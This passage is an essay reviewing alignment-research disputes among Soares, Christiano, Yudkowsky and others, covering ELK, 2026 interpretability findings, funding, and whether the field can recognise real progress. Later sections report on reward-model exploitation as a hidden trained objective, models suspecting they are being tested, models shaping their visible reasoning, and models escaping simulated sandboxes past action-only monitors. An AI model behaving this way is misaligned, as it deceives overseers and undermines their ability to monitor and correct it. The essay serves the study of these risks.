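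Soares thought it much more likely that one of a hundred direct attempts at the problem would succeed than that the problem did not exist. Ngo and Shah were less sure that it existed. Ngo tentatively gave Soares's view a probability of about 20 per cent. Shah thought the sharp left turn unlikely and was trying to solve alignment for the kind of future he expected, mainly by making the people who oversee a system better able to detect problems in its results and reasoning. He agreed that if Soares was right, his approaches would not help much unless they succeeded wildly.

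But even Ngo's figure supports part of the complaint. Soares estimated that three to six people were doing the foundational work he favoured, in a field that then had about 300 technical researchers. That means 1 or 2 per cent of the field was working on a possibility to which Ngo gave odds of one in five. The two percentages need not match, because it may be better to work on a less likely problem if researchers can make more progress on it. Still, the gap is large enough that someone could reject most of Soares's pessimism and agree that the hard problem was getting too little attention.

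Three weeks earlier, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano had conceded that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties. He blamed people's preference for tractable research and a low level of concern for the long-term future. He wrote that researchers in most fields pick problems that are just barely out of reach, but the alignment problem matters whether or not anyone can solve it, and nobody is making sure that "the game is 'fair'".

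Christiano and Soares both thought that much of the field was working on the wrong things, but they disagreed about which things. Christiano regarded ELK as a direct attempt at the central difficulties, while Soares put it among the plans that assumed the central difficulty away. A funder who heard only that both men considered most projects misdirected would not know whether to fund ARC.

### Whose account was too vague

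Christiano replied to Soares in a long comment under the post. He explained that researchers at ARC write down specific ways a system's abilities could extend far beyond its training. For example, the system might have a model of cause and effect that holds in unfamiliar situations, or it might keep learning by trial and error once it is in use. The researchers then ask whether a proposed alignment method would extend equally far, and add any gap to their list of problems. Christiano guessed that Soares was doing something similar, but much more informally and in private, so others saw only the resulting vague intuitions. He thought it unhelpful to talk about a "capabilities well" without describing what it looked like and why particular methods would fail there.

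Christiano went through some possibilities himself. A trained system might run its own internal search for strategies that work well. Developers could not apply their alignment methods directly to that search, so they would have to train the system to keep the search aligned. Christiano considered this a real difficulty but saw no reason in principle why developers couldn't overcome it. More subtly, patterns of thought inside a system might compete, and the ones best at gaining influence might win without the system having predicted that they would work well. He found this trickier and admitted that ARC was not yet working on part of it.

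A system might also deliberately improve its own way of thinking. Christiano hoped that a system aligned up to that point would want to stay aligned and would look out for dangers in its new methods. It might still fail to stay aligned, just as people who want humanity to flourish might build an AI with different goals. But he thought developers should treat this risk much like the problems of future generations, by leaving their successors well placed to solve it.

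ARC intended to update the reporter continually so that it would not lose track of the system. Researchers would assume they had a good reporter before a single step of training and ask how to get a good one after that step. Christiano therefore took Soares's objection to mean that ELK might be unsolvable, and he could not see why Soares thought so. He conceded that Soares might reasonably find ARC's hopes too vague to engage with, since he felt much the same about Soares's arguments.

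Wentworth defended vague intuitions. He argued that stating a problem precisely can be the hardest part of solving it, in which case people who work only on problems they can already state will never solve it. He also argued that when many different plans seem to fail for similar reasons, a researcher should take the pattern seriously even before being able to define it. He compared Christiano's attitude to saying that nobody can have any idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial has finished.

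Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant only examples of how particular approaches would fail, which did not have to be formal. He did not think the idea of a sharp left turn came from any such examples. He said the alignment methods proposed so far all failed for more basic reasons. Nobody could point to a method that overcame those and then failed in a way that only the sharp left turn explained. He imagined a cryptographer working on a known attack, in which an eavesdropper secretly sits between two people exchanging messages. A sceptic objects that the real problem is that security is hard, and that the cryptographer is ignoring unknown dangers. Christiano thought that people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks and learn about deeper problems by studying those risks.

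Christiano has the stronger case on ELK. Soares used the sharp left turn as a reason to reject a specific plan, and ARC could respond only if it knew what sort of system the plan had to handle. Wentworth's argument supports the more modest claim that researchers may choose what to work on because of a suspicion they cannot yet spell out, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to share that suspicion.

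But someone else working on ELK partly supported Soares. This commenter thought ELK was meant as one part of giving a system the right objective, not as a way to address the sharp left turn. Soares seemed to be worried about whether a system would really adopt the objective it was given. If this is correct, Soares was right that ELK did not solve his problem, but wrong to present it as a failed attempt to do so.

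### What later researchers might think of

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano had made a more general argument about how to criticise a research plan. He wrote that Yudkowsky often objects to one particular way of carrying out a project, such as using interpretability tools in training. But the people who eventually do the work will choose the details, and they need only one version that succeeds. A critic who expects the whole approach to fail, he argued, must at least address the best existing version and must also consider whether the objection would still be hard to overcome once researchers knew more.

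Christiano thought Yudkowsky applied a double standard here, being appropriately open-minded about unknown ways a future AI might cause trouble but much less so about unknown ways future researchers might prevent it.

The argument was aimed at Yudkowsky, and it affects only some of Soares's verdicts. It does not answer the complaint that a project would not help even if it succeeded, because cleverer researchers would only be better at reaching the wrong goal. It does weaken his prediction that the ELK reporter would stop working just when it was needed, since later researchers might design a reporter he had not imagined.

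Soares's answer would probably be the one he gave to his imaginary Ngo and Shah. He admitted that clever ideas might be enough, but all the ones he had considered looked to him as though they would fail, so he asked whether they had any others. Ngo replied that unexpected ideas are, by definition, ones that nobody has considered yet. Ngo knew this was frustrating because it made his position impossible to refute. He still wanted more people to look for such ideas rather than wait for them, particularly in case the problem was as hard as Soares believed.

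### Going round on purpose

Cotton-Barratt accepted that he was not working on the hard part of alignment, but he rejected the charge that he had missed the point. In a comment on Soares's post, he explained that truthful AI had never been an attempt to solve the hard part. He hoped that institutions for keeping AI truthful would leave society better able to deal with difficult problems, including alignment. The work might also attract talented people who would not otherwise take up the subject, and some of what they learned about making systems truthful would probably be useful for aligning them. The truthful AI paper's appendix on alignment had stated that work on truthfulness would meet many of the same difficulties as other alignment work, and its main author agreed with Cotton-Barratt.

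Cotton-Barratt also had a reason for not attacking the central problem directly. He could see that something was there, but not clearly, and he feared that work begun too soon would miss it completely. He preferred to work on related questions and return from time to time to see whether the central one had become clearer. He compared this to the "rising sea" of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who liked to build up general theory around a problem until it gave way, as water slowly softens a nut. Cotton-Barratt admitted that he might never solve the central problem this way.

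He did not want everybody to work this way. He agreed that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems, and he wished many others would spend at least a little time trying to understand them.

Christiano defended indirect work on different grounds. His own research was about cases in which almost everything goes wrong, but he thought a large part of humanity's chance of survival came from easier ones. He argued that alignment might turn out to be manageable in many different ways, and that a project that helps in only one of them can still be worthwhile. But he warned against planning as though a convenient assumption were true, because even if alignment is easy, a person who guesses the reason in advance will probably guess wrong.

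This is a good defence of any single indirect project, and Soares had already accepted most of it, since he liked having some people try to work around the central problem. But it does not justify nearly everyone in the field doing so. Even if each researcher has a sensible reason to leave that problem for later, hardly anybody may end up working on it.

### Interpretability in 2026

Soares thought interpretability would solve the hard problem only if three things were true. The tools would have to keep working when a system that had made the leap was thinking about difficult concepts. The system would have to be built so that people could aim it at a concept they chose. And the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding of the system to do that. He doubted all three, but he thought interpretability was a bit more likely to succeed than natural abstractions. Christiano agreed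 that interpretability was hard and that many people were too optimistic about it, but he thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic and mostly ignorant of the state of the field.

The first stage of the work is to interpret a network. A network contains many simple units called neurons, each of which responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. Researchers once hoped to work out what each neuron did, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one well-known case, the same neuron fired when an image model saw a cat's face and when it saw the front end of a car. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and instead studied a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which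 they trained to approximate what the network would look like with its concepts separated.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. He re-examined InceptionV1, an image model in which researchers had found hardly any readable neurons in the last layer. He blames ordinary design faults, made worse by weak tools. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret with later design improvements and the same model size and training data. One neuron that responds to both cats and cars was apparently responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. Cammarata now believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

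Others have reached similar conclusions by measuring language models. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation with neurons takes no more active units than describing it with sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's technical follow-up in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that any one computation uses few enough neurons, and that those neurons are predictable enough, for short descriptions to be useful.

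In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open model from Meta adds the name John when the text is about either of two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled a fact.

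Understanding a single neuron is not enough to understand a network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs. For every token, the test keeps only the most active neurons and switches off the rest, while allowing the model's predictions to get no more than 2.9 per cent worse. Tigges and colleagues had met that limit with about 8 per cent of the relevant neurons, but in only one model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has so many more in total.

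This matters for Soares's first condition, because he wanted to know whether the tools would keep up as systems became more capable. If each neuron stays readable but twenty times as many are involved in every token, a person has far more to read and fit together. AI agents could do much of that reading, and Cammarata proposes using them to run large-scale experiments. People would then have to rely on the agents' account of what they found.

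Researchers disagree about how much the new results change. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) noted that outsiders cannot check whether the methods work on the companies' own models, whose designs are secret, but thought it reasonable to expect that some would.

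Soares was also interested in whether people could use their understanding of a system to redirect it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Adding a chosen neuron's usual contribution steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need special training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

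The same study shows why looking inside a model is useful. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then test it with questions. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model treated this way could fail the questions and still contain the answers.

These advances since 2022 make ambitious interpretability somewhat more plausible than Soares thought, but they do not meet his conditions. Steering a current model for one conversation is much easier than giving a far more capable system a goal that it keeps.

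Soares also complained that interpretability researchers aimed too low. This was not quite fair to Anthropic's team, whose main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work. But Lindsey said in December 2026 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour that models no longer reveal in their written reasoning and to find out what caused particular incidents. Nanda, whose name Soares had attached to the interpretability plan, also came to doubt that anyone would fully translate a leading model into human-readable logic, according to the podcast notes *Reverse-Engineering the AI Mind*.

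Anthropic has good reasons for the change, because its staff need to understand the problems its present models cause. But one of the few teams that had been trying to understand networks completely has moved much of its effort to nearer goals, which is the effect Soares complained about. This happened in the same year that other researchers found signs that the larger task might be easier than they had feared.

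### Training and politics since 2022

The evidence on the training plans has grown but has not settled the argument. Soares dismissed Ngo and Shah's approach as training carefully and hoping for the best, and asked them for specific methods. Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice and stories about admirable AIs have since provided some, but those methods have not yet been tested through a leap in AI ability.

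In an imagined dialogue with Critch, Soares said that the chance to get the leading AI companies to co-operate had passed in about 2015. When the imagined Critch suggested global regulation instead, Soares replied that it could not be done, and that people who wanted to prove him wrong should practise on pandemic preparedness. He called sufficiently good global co-ordination "a win condition", but he thought the world was nowhere near it and would still need technical solutions. A later commenter on the post thought events had moved in Critch's favour, but not enough to make success more likely than not.

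Soares was right that a treaty cannot solve the problem of how to aim an AI. But the following year his own institute, MIRI, turned from research to policy and chose a plan of the kind he had classed as a way around that problem.

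## Whether the field can tell real progress from noise

Soares and Christiano disagreed about whether ELK addressed the central difficulty of alignment, and neither could name a result that would settle the question. Yudkowsky thinks the whole field has this problem. In point 38 of his list, he wrote that the field was making no real progress and would not be able to recognise real progress if it occurred.

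### How a field could fill up with noise

Yudkowsky believes the problems that matter are out of reach, so the field consists of people who were willing to work in it anyway. He says almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, then publish a paper reporting success and get funding. Because they can do that, they have little reason to take on a harder, more unpleasant problem and fail at it.

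Researchers in every field like to report success. A drug company stands to make a lot of money from a new drug, but a large trial can still show that the drug doesn't work. Alignment researchers have no equivalent trial for the systems that worry them most, because nobody has built those systems yet. *Eli's shortform feed* similarly suggests that taking on an ambitious problem such as AI risk can be easier and safer than trying to make a successful dating app, because without good feedback nobody fails completely and visibly, and so nobody learns as much.

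On this account, a billion dollars would pay for many more papers of the same kind and make any progress elsewhere harder to find. In point 40, Yudkowsky says that funders cannot tell good work from bad either, unless he evaluates everything for them, which he does not have the stamina to do. He had slightly more hope for a promise to pay large sums to people after they had produced good work. That scheme would still need someone to judge the work, though finished work gives a judge more evidence than a proposal does.

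### An illustrative calculation

Extra money could do harm, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose 20 of a field's 1,000 projects make real progress. Reviewers flag 80 per cent of those 20 as promising, along with 10 per cent of the rest. They have then flagged 16 real projects and 98 others, so about 14 per cent of the flagged projects are real.

If reviewers could not recognise real progress, they would flag real and worthless projects at the same rate. Suppose the field had 1,000 projects, 20 of them real, and reviewers flagged 10 per cent of each kind. They would flag 2 real projects and 98 worthless ones. Only 2 per cent of the flagged projects would be real, the same share as in the whole field, so the reviewing would not have helped to identify real progress.

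Now suppose new funding pays for 9,000 more projects, of which only 18 are real. The better reviewers, as accurate as before, flag about 30 real projects and 996 others. The share of flagged projects that are real falls to about 3 per cent. Someone with time to read 50 flagged papers now finds one or two real advances instead of about seven, even though the field is producing nearly twice as many.

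| Invented situation | Real projects flagged | Others flagged | Share that are real | Real advances in 50 flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 projects, fairly good reviewers | 16 | 98 | 14% | 7 |
| 1,000 projects, no recognition function | 2 | 98 | 2% | 1 |
| 10,000 projects, the new ones much worse | 30 | 996 | 3% | 1 or 2 |
| 10,000 projects, the new ones as good as the old | 160 | 980 | 14% | 7 |
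| 10,000 projects, the new ones much worse, with a second independent check | 24 | 100 | 20% | 10 |

So Yudkowsky could be right about the money even if he is wrong that the field has no recognition function. Even when reviewers catch four out of five real advances, those advances can still be hard to find among the other projects. But this happens only if the new projects are much worse than the old ones, as in the example, where one old project in 50 is real but only one new project in 500 is. If the new projects were as good as the old, readers would find real advances as often as before, and the field would have ten times as many of them.

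The argument also assumes that readers can't tell the old projects from the new, since otherwise they could keep reading only the old ones, and that the money doesn't pay for more reading. Ten times as many readers would find about 15 real advances in total, up from seven, although each reader would find the work more frustrating.

Yudkowsky argues that the new projects are likely to be worse because money attracts people who want to look successful, but he doesn't measure the projects' quality. The estimates of the field's growth since 2022 count researchers without assessing their work.

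The last row of the table shows how much a second check could help. If another group of reviewers checks every paper the first group flagged, and makes errors at the same rate but independently, the share of papers flagged by both groups that are real progress rises to about 20 per cent, which is higher than before the money arrived. If the second group wrongly flags the same papers as the first, the share stays at about 3 per cent.

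### Judges who make the same mistakes

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has long worked on debate, a kind of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue against each other and people judge who is right. In *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026), Yudkowsky recalls asking him in a public conversation that year what would happen if human judges tended to accept the same bad steps in an argument. Many judges can cancel out one another's random errors, but not an error that most of them share.

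Yudkowsky then pointed out that debate would not work if the judges tossed coins, and asked what property judges need, besides freedom from shared bias, that coins lack. Irving replied that it was a good question and that he might have to get back to Yudkowsky on it.

Yudkowsky thinks the history of science supports his worry. Individuals have sometimes reached the right answer long before the decisive experiment, but their colleagues usually could not tell until then that they were right. A commenter on the essay offered mathematics as a counterexample, since mathematicians mostly agree on which arguments are correct without doing experiments. This is a good answer to the claim that groups can never judge arguments, but it helps alignment only in part. Mathematicians can check that a theorem about AI systems follows from its assumptions, but they also need a way to find out whether those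 assumptions are true of a real system.

Another commenter, who did not think debate was a good plan, said that the objection applied to every plan. If people did all the alignment research themselves, they would also argue about it, and somebody would have to decide who was right. The commenter therefore thought it fairer to imagine an unusually patient and discerning judge, and to treat getting such a judge as a separate problem. Yudkowsky's question shows that debate still requires good judgement, but so does every rival method.

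Irving himself criticizes the experiments in this area. In a known problem with debate, a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. Irving wrote that the scalable oversight experiments that followed the original work were too weak to detect this problem. Researchers then had less reason to study it in detail. He also complained that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. His criticism is very close to point 38, since an experiment that could not have revealed a failure looks like a success.

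### Yudkowsky's own way of sorting

Yudkowsky believes that progress can be recognised and that he can often do it himself. *Cat-Belling Problems*, most of which he drafted in 2021, explains how. The title comes from the fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on the cat and then realise that none of them can do it. Yudkowsky continues the story with a young mouse who proposes a bell that rings at any angle, a collar coated in glow-in-the-dark paint, and a meeting to choose who will attach it. An old mouse keeps asking how anyone could get a collar round the neck of a cat that kills within half a second, but the other mice are more interested in the paint.

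Yudkowsky advises asking an inventor for the one idea that overcomes the hardest step. If the inventor starts explaining the rest of the machinery instead, Yudkowsky loses hope. He learned this partly from a man on a mailing list in the 1990s who claimed to have designed a spaceship drive that moved forward without pushing anything backwards. The man had a spreadsheet to prove it, which he kept secret. Nobody needed to see the spreadsheet to know it contained an error, because every part of the machine obeyed the conservation of momentum, so the whole machine had to obey it too.

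The method works well on the spaceship because everyone who knows physics agrees about the obstacle. One commenter objected that a critic must state the rule before asking which step breaks it. Alignment has no law as well established as the conservation of momentum, and researchers disagree about which step is the hard one. Yudkowsky concedes that people can unfairly demand too simple an answer, like someone who refuses to believe in evolution until a biologist names the moment when a monkey gave birth to a human. His method can expose a plan that ignores an agreed difficulty, but it can't settle a case like ELK, where the two sides disagree about what the difficulty is.

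### Learning before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano mainly replies that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He points out that researchers already have small models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. All of these let a researcher fail in a way that other people can see.

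Christiano still grants a good deal of the complaint. Scientists often settle arguments about method slowly, by finding out what works. Companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not have to settle these arguments in time. Researchers will also have no clear way to know which of their small models resembles the real danger. He therefore expects some of the biggest questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, since a company may carry on even after researchers find that a method fails, but affects the scientific problem much less.

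Yudkowsky's list is less extreme on this point than Christiano suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he thinks experiments will help only if researchers correctly predict which problems will appear later, produce them early, and find solutions that still work on a much more capable system. He and Christiano therefore disagree mostly about how often researchers will do all three. Experiments on present models can gradually show whether researchers can realistically meet the first two conditions, but not the third.

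Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky about the state of the field but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about funding. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he wrote that very little research both addressed the core difficulties and had a plan for solving them within five years. But he thought this was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable. He argued that the effort so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so it should be no surprise that it had not been enough to align a more advanced system.

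Aschenbrenner wanted billion-dollar projects modelled on the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. He estimated that machine learning had at least 100,000 researchers, roughly 300 for every alignment researcher, and that OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven people. He expected money and a sense of urgency to attract excellent people from machine learning, who would test ideas on real models. In the invented example, these recruits would make the new projects at least as good as the old ones, so the extra money would produce more progress without making it harder to find.

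Aschenbrenner's survey of the field also gives Yudkowsky some support. Aschenbrenner was sceptical of ARC's mathematical work, compared interpretability to making a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics, and doubted that MIRI's abstract research would help. A funder who shared his doubts might have passed over work that Christiano or Soares considered essential. If people in the field could recognise progress, they ought to agree more about where to look for it.

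### Finding a fault that someone has hidden

One way to test whether researchers can recognise something is to hide it and ask them to find it. Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to give whatever answers it predicted would score well with reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when users would not want those answers.

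The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data, eliciting revealing behaviour from the model, and examining its internal workings with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the objective.

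This is evidence against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because people who did not know the answer found it and others could check that they were right. Researchers can also use the test to compare tools, and Shone and Dunlap used a similar one in their work on neurons.

But three successes out of four correspond only to the 80 per cent in the invented example, the rate at which reviewers recognise a real advance. The experiment used one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it could not show how often the teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model without one. In the example, the 10 per cent rate of false alarms made the real advances hard to pick out. The teams were also looking for a fault that people had designed. Nobody knows whether a fault that arose by itself in a more capable system would be as easy to find, and researchers would have no known answer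 to check their findings against.

### Outside reviews of a company's case

When a company argues that a real model is safe, reviewers have to judge the evidence without knowing whether it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about. The report based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and the company's own assessments of the new models.

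METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

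METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but their agreement alone doesn't show that alignment research had progressed. By METR's reasoning, the risk could have been just as low if nobody had made any progress on alignment.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and after hearing the company's comments METR made only minor changes that did not alter its conclusions.

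METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about how far AI might speed up research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access for its review of the same subject in the August report. In that *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

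These reviews show that people in the field can notice when evidence falls short and will say so about one of the field's most important employers. That is a large part of telling progress from noise. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that rejecting a weak argument is easier than knowing when an argument is good enough, and METR has not yet had to certify a system capable of catastrophe.

### Models that suspect a test

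All these methods depend on a model behaving in tests roughly as it would elsewhere. In point 13 of his list, Yudkowsky warned that a system might learn to look more aligned than it was. He reasoned that if this deception appeared about midway through the order in which problems emerge, around half of the problems would first appear when a system could already hide them. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. He argued that solving it would let them go on to study the other problems, while failing to solve it would be fatal whether or not they had noticed the rest.

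Developers now have to allow for models' awareness of testing when they interpret their results. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 the institute tested before release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This does not prove that the model behaved better as a result, but it makes good scores harder to trust. Anthropic had already warned, in the limitations of its August report, that awareness of testing might be more common than the company believed.

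Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable too. AISI found the trend Lindsey described, in which models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. It also found that models have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In another test, AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI does not think any other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

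This is the most worrying evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because it means the field could become worse at recognising a bad model while its published scores improve. But AISI had explained in May how oversight was likely to weaken, and then measured whether it did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties tracked are weakening, some faster than expected. Researchers with no way to tell real progress from noise could not have found that out. The field can at least tell that some of its instruments are getting worse, which gives it a chance to stop relying on them.

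### What funders can judge

Yudkowsky bases his case against the funders largely on their forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a major funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, once offered prizes for essays disputing its view of AI. According to *Cat-Belling Problems*, it thought AGI would most likely arrive around 2050 and put the risk of catastrophe from it at 5 per cent. Yudkowsky writes that all the prizes went to essays arguing for later dates and lower risks, although somebody had already published an essay correctly explaining why 2050 was too late.

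Yudkowsky (2025) had made a broader complaint a few months earlier. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that badly reasoned beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be had controlled Open Philanthropy's spending. He presented the claim as one he needed to check and asked readers to refute it.

The contest is a good example of judges apparently sharing a mistake, but it is weaker evidence about their ability to judge research, since someone can be wrong about when AGI will arrive and right about whether an interpretability method works. A commenter on *Cat-Belling Problems* noted that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had praised the report behind the 2050 estimate and then moved its dates earlier. At least one reader had therefore found the argument useful without accepting its conclusion.

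At least one funder now plans to spend on the scale of Yudkowsky's hypothetical billion dollars. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Not all of this is for alignment research, but the total is much more than the field could have spent in 2022.

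The organisation also decides faster now. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking to the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Yudkowsky doubts that brilliant people from other fields will find the real difficulties.

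In the invented example, removing a second independent check would do a lot of damage. But slow decisions also do harm, particularly if transformative AI is only a few years away, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may be. The organisation says it still turns down many proposals, including good ones.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Irving. According to Resolution's launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the initial funding at $108 million, with another $52 million depending on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

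The funder was relying mainly on its confidence in the people at Resolution, and the conditions on the $52 million do not include any research result. That is understandable for a new organisation, but it means Resolution could receive all the money before anyone knew whether its work was real progress.

Some features of the bet address Yudkowsky's complaint. Resolution's stated aim is to speed up alignment that people can have more confidence in, or else to find evidence of why alignment is hard. If the funder counts the second outcome as a success, the researchers have less reason to pretend they have achieved the first. Resolution also prefers theory and rigorous experiments to raising benchmark scores, because theorists have more ways to find out they are wrong. It is also a good sign that Irving, who will now decide what counts as a result, has publicly criticised experiments that were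 too weak to detect a known problem.

Outsiders have fewer projects to sort through when a funder makes one large grant instead of thousands of small ones, but a mistake costs more. Resolution will pass a small part of its money to other researchers, so it will have to judge their work too. Coefficient Giving is hiring more people to assess grants and reports that staff time is now the main limit on what it can achieve.

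## Whether researchers lack the ability to find the difficulties themselves

Coefficient Giving backed Resolution mainly because it trusted the people involved. Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone in alignment has earned that trust. In points 37 and 39 to 41 of his 2022 list, he argues that the crucial ability is to notice lethal difficulties before anyone else points them out. He also says there that he had tried very hard to find a replacement for himself and failed. Readers can check some of these claims against what other researchers had already written, but they have no way to check others.

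### Optimists who have not yet failed

Point 37 describes a common career path in which a hopeful young scientist takes on a hard problem, ignores veterans who warn that it is harder than it looks, fails for some years, and becomes a veteran too. Some fields are too new to have veterans. Yudkowsky's example is the 1956 summer project on AI at Dartmouth College. Its organisers wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer.

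The Dartmouth group lived to find out that it was wrong. Nobody will get that chance if the first big failure in alignment kills everyone, so Yudkowsky tells researchers to become cynical veterans now. His reasoning is sound for anyone who can predict that next year's evidence will make them more pessimistic, since they already have a reason to be more pessimistic today. But to predict that, researchers would have to know that alignment is one of the problems that turn out worse than expected, which is the point in dispute.

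In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that Yudkowsky's claims about how research works are not based on the history of science, familiarity with working academic disciplines, or research experience. He also thinks Yudkowsky slides from doubting that people will solve a problem easily to doubting that they will solve it at all. Dartmouth illustrates the difference, because the organisers were wrong by decades, but machines now use language and solve problems once reserved for people.

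Yudkowsky could accept that, because he does not think alignment is impossible either. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He expects the solutions to look simple in hindsight, like ReLU, a function that replaces the negative numbers in a neural network with zero. Networks learn much better with ReLU than with the more complicated function most of them used before, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. Point 37 is more about time and second chances than about talent, because even a genius would not have the textbook on the first critical try.

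### Noticing a problem without being told

In point 39, Yudkowsky says he worked out the dangers from "the null string", a programmer's term for no input, meaning that nobody had argued him into seeing them. He finds it hard to expect real alignment work from a person who waited for someone else to persuade them. He admits that he does not understand the ability to notice these dangers unprompted and cannot teach it, but guesses that it is related to security mindset.

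The term "security mindset" comes from computer security. According to a reader's summary of Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, keeping a system secure takes some deeper skill than ordinary paranoia, which is roughly the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one. An engineer with ordinary paranoia might encrypt the file of customers' passwords and guard the key. An engineer with a security mindset would ask why the company needs to keep the passwords at all. It could store a scrambled version of each, which is enough to check a login but hard to turn back into the password. That design gives some protection even against a thief whose method nobody foresaw.

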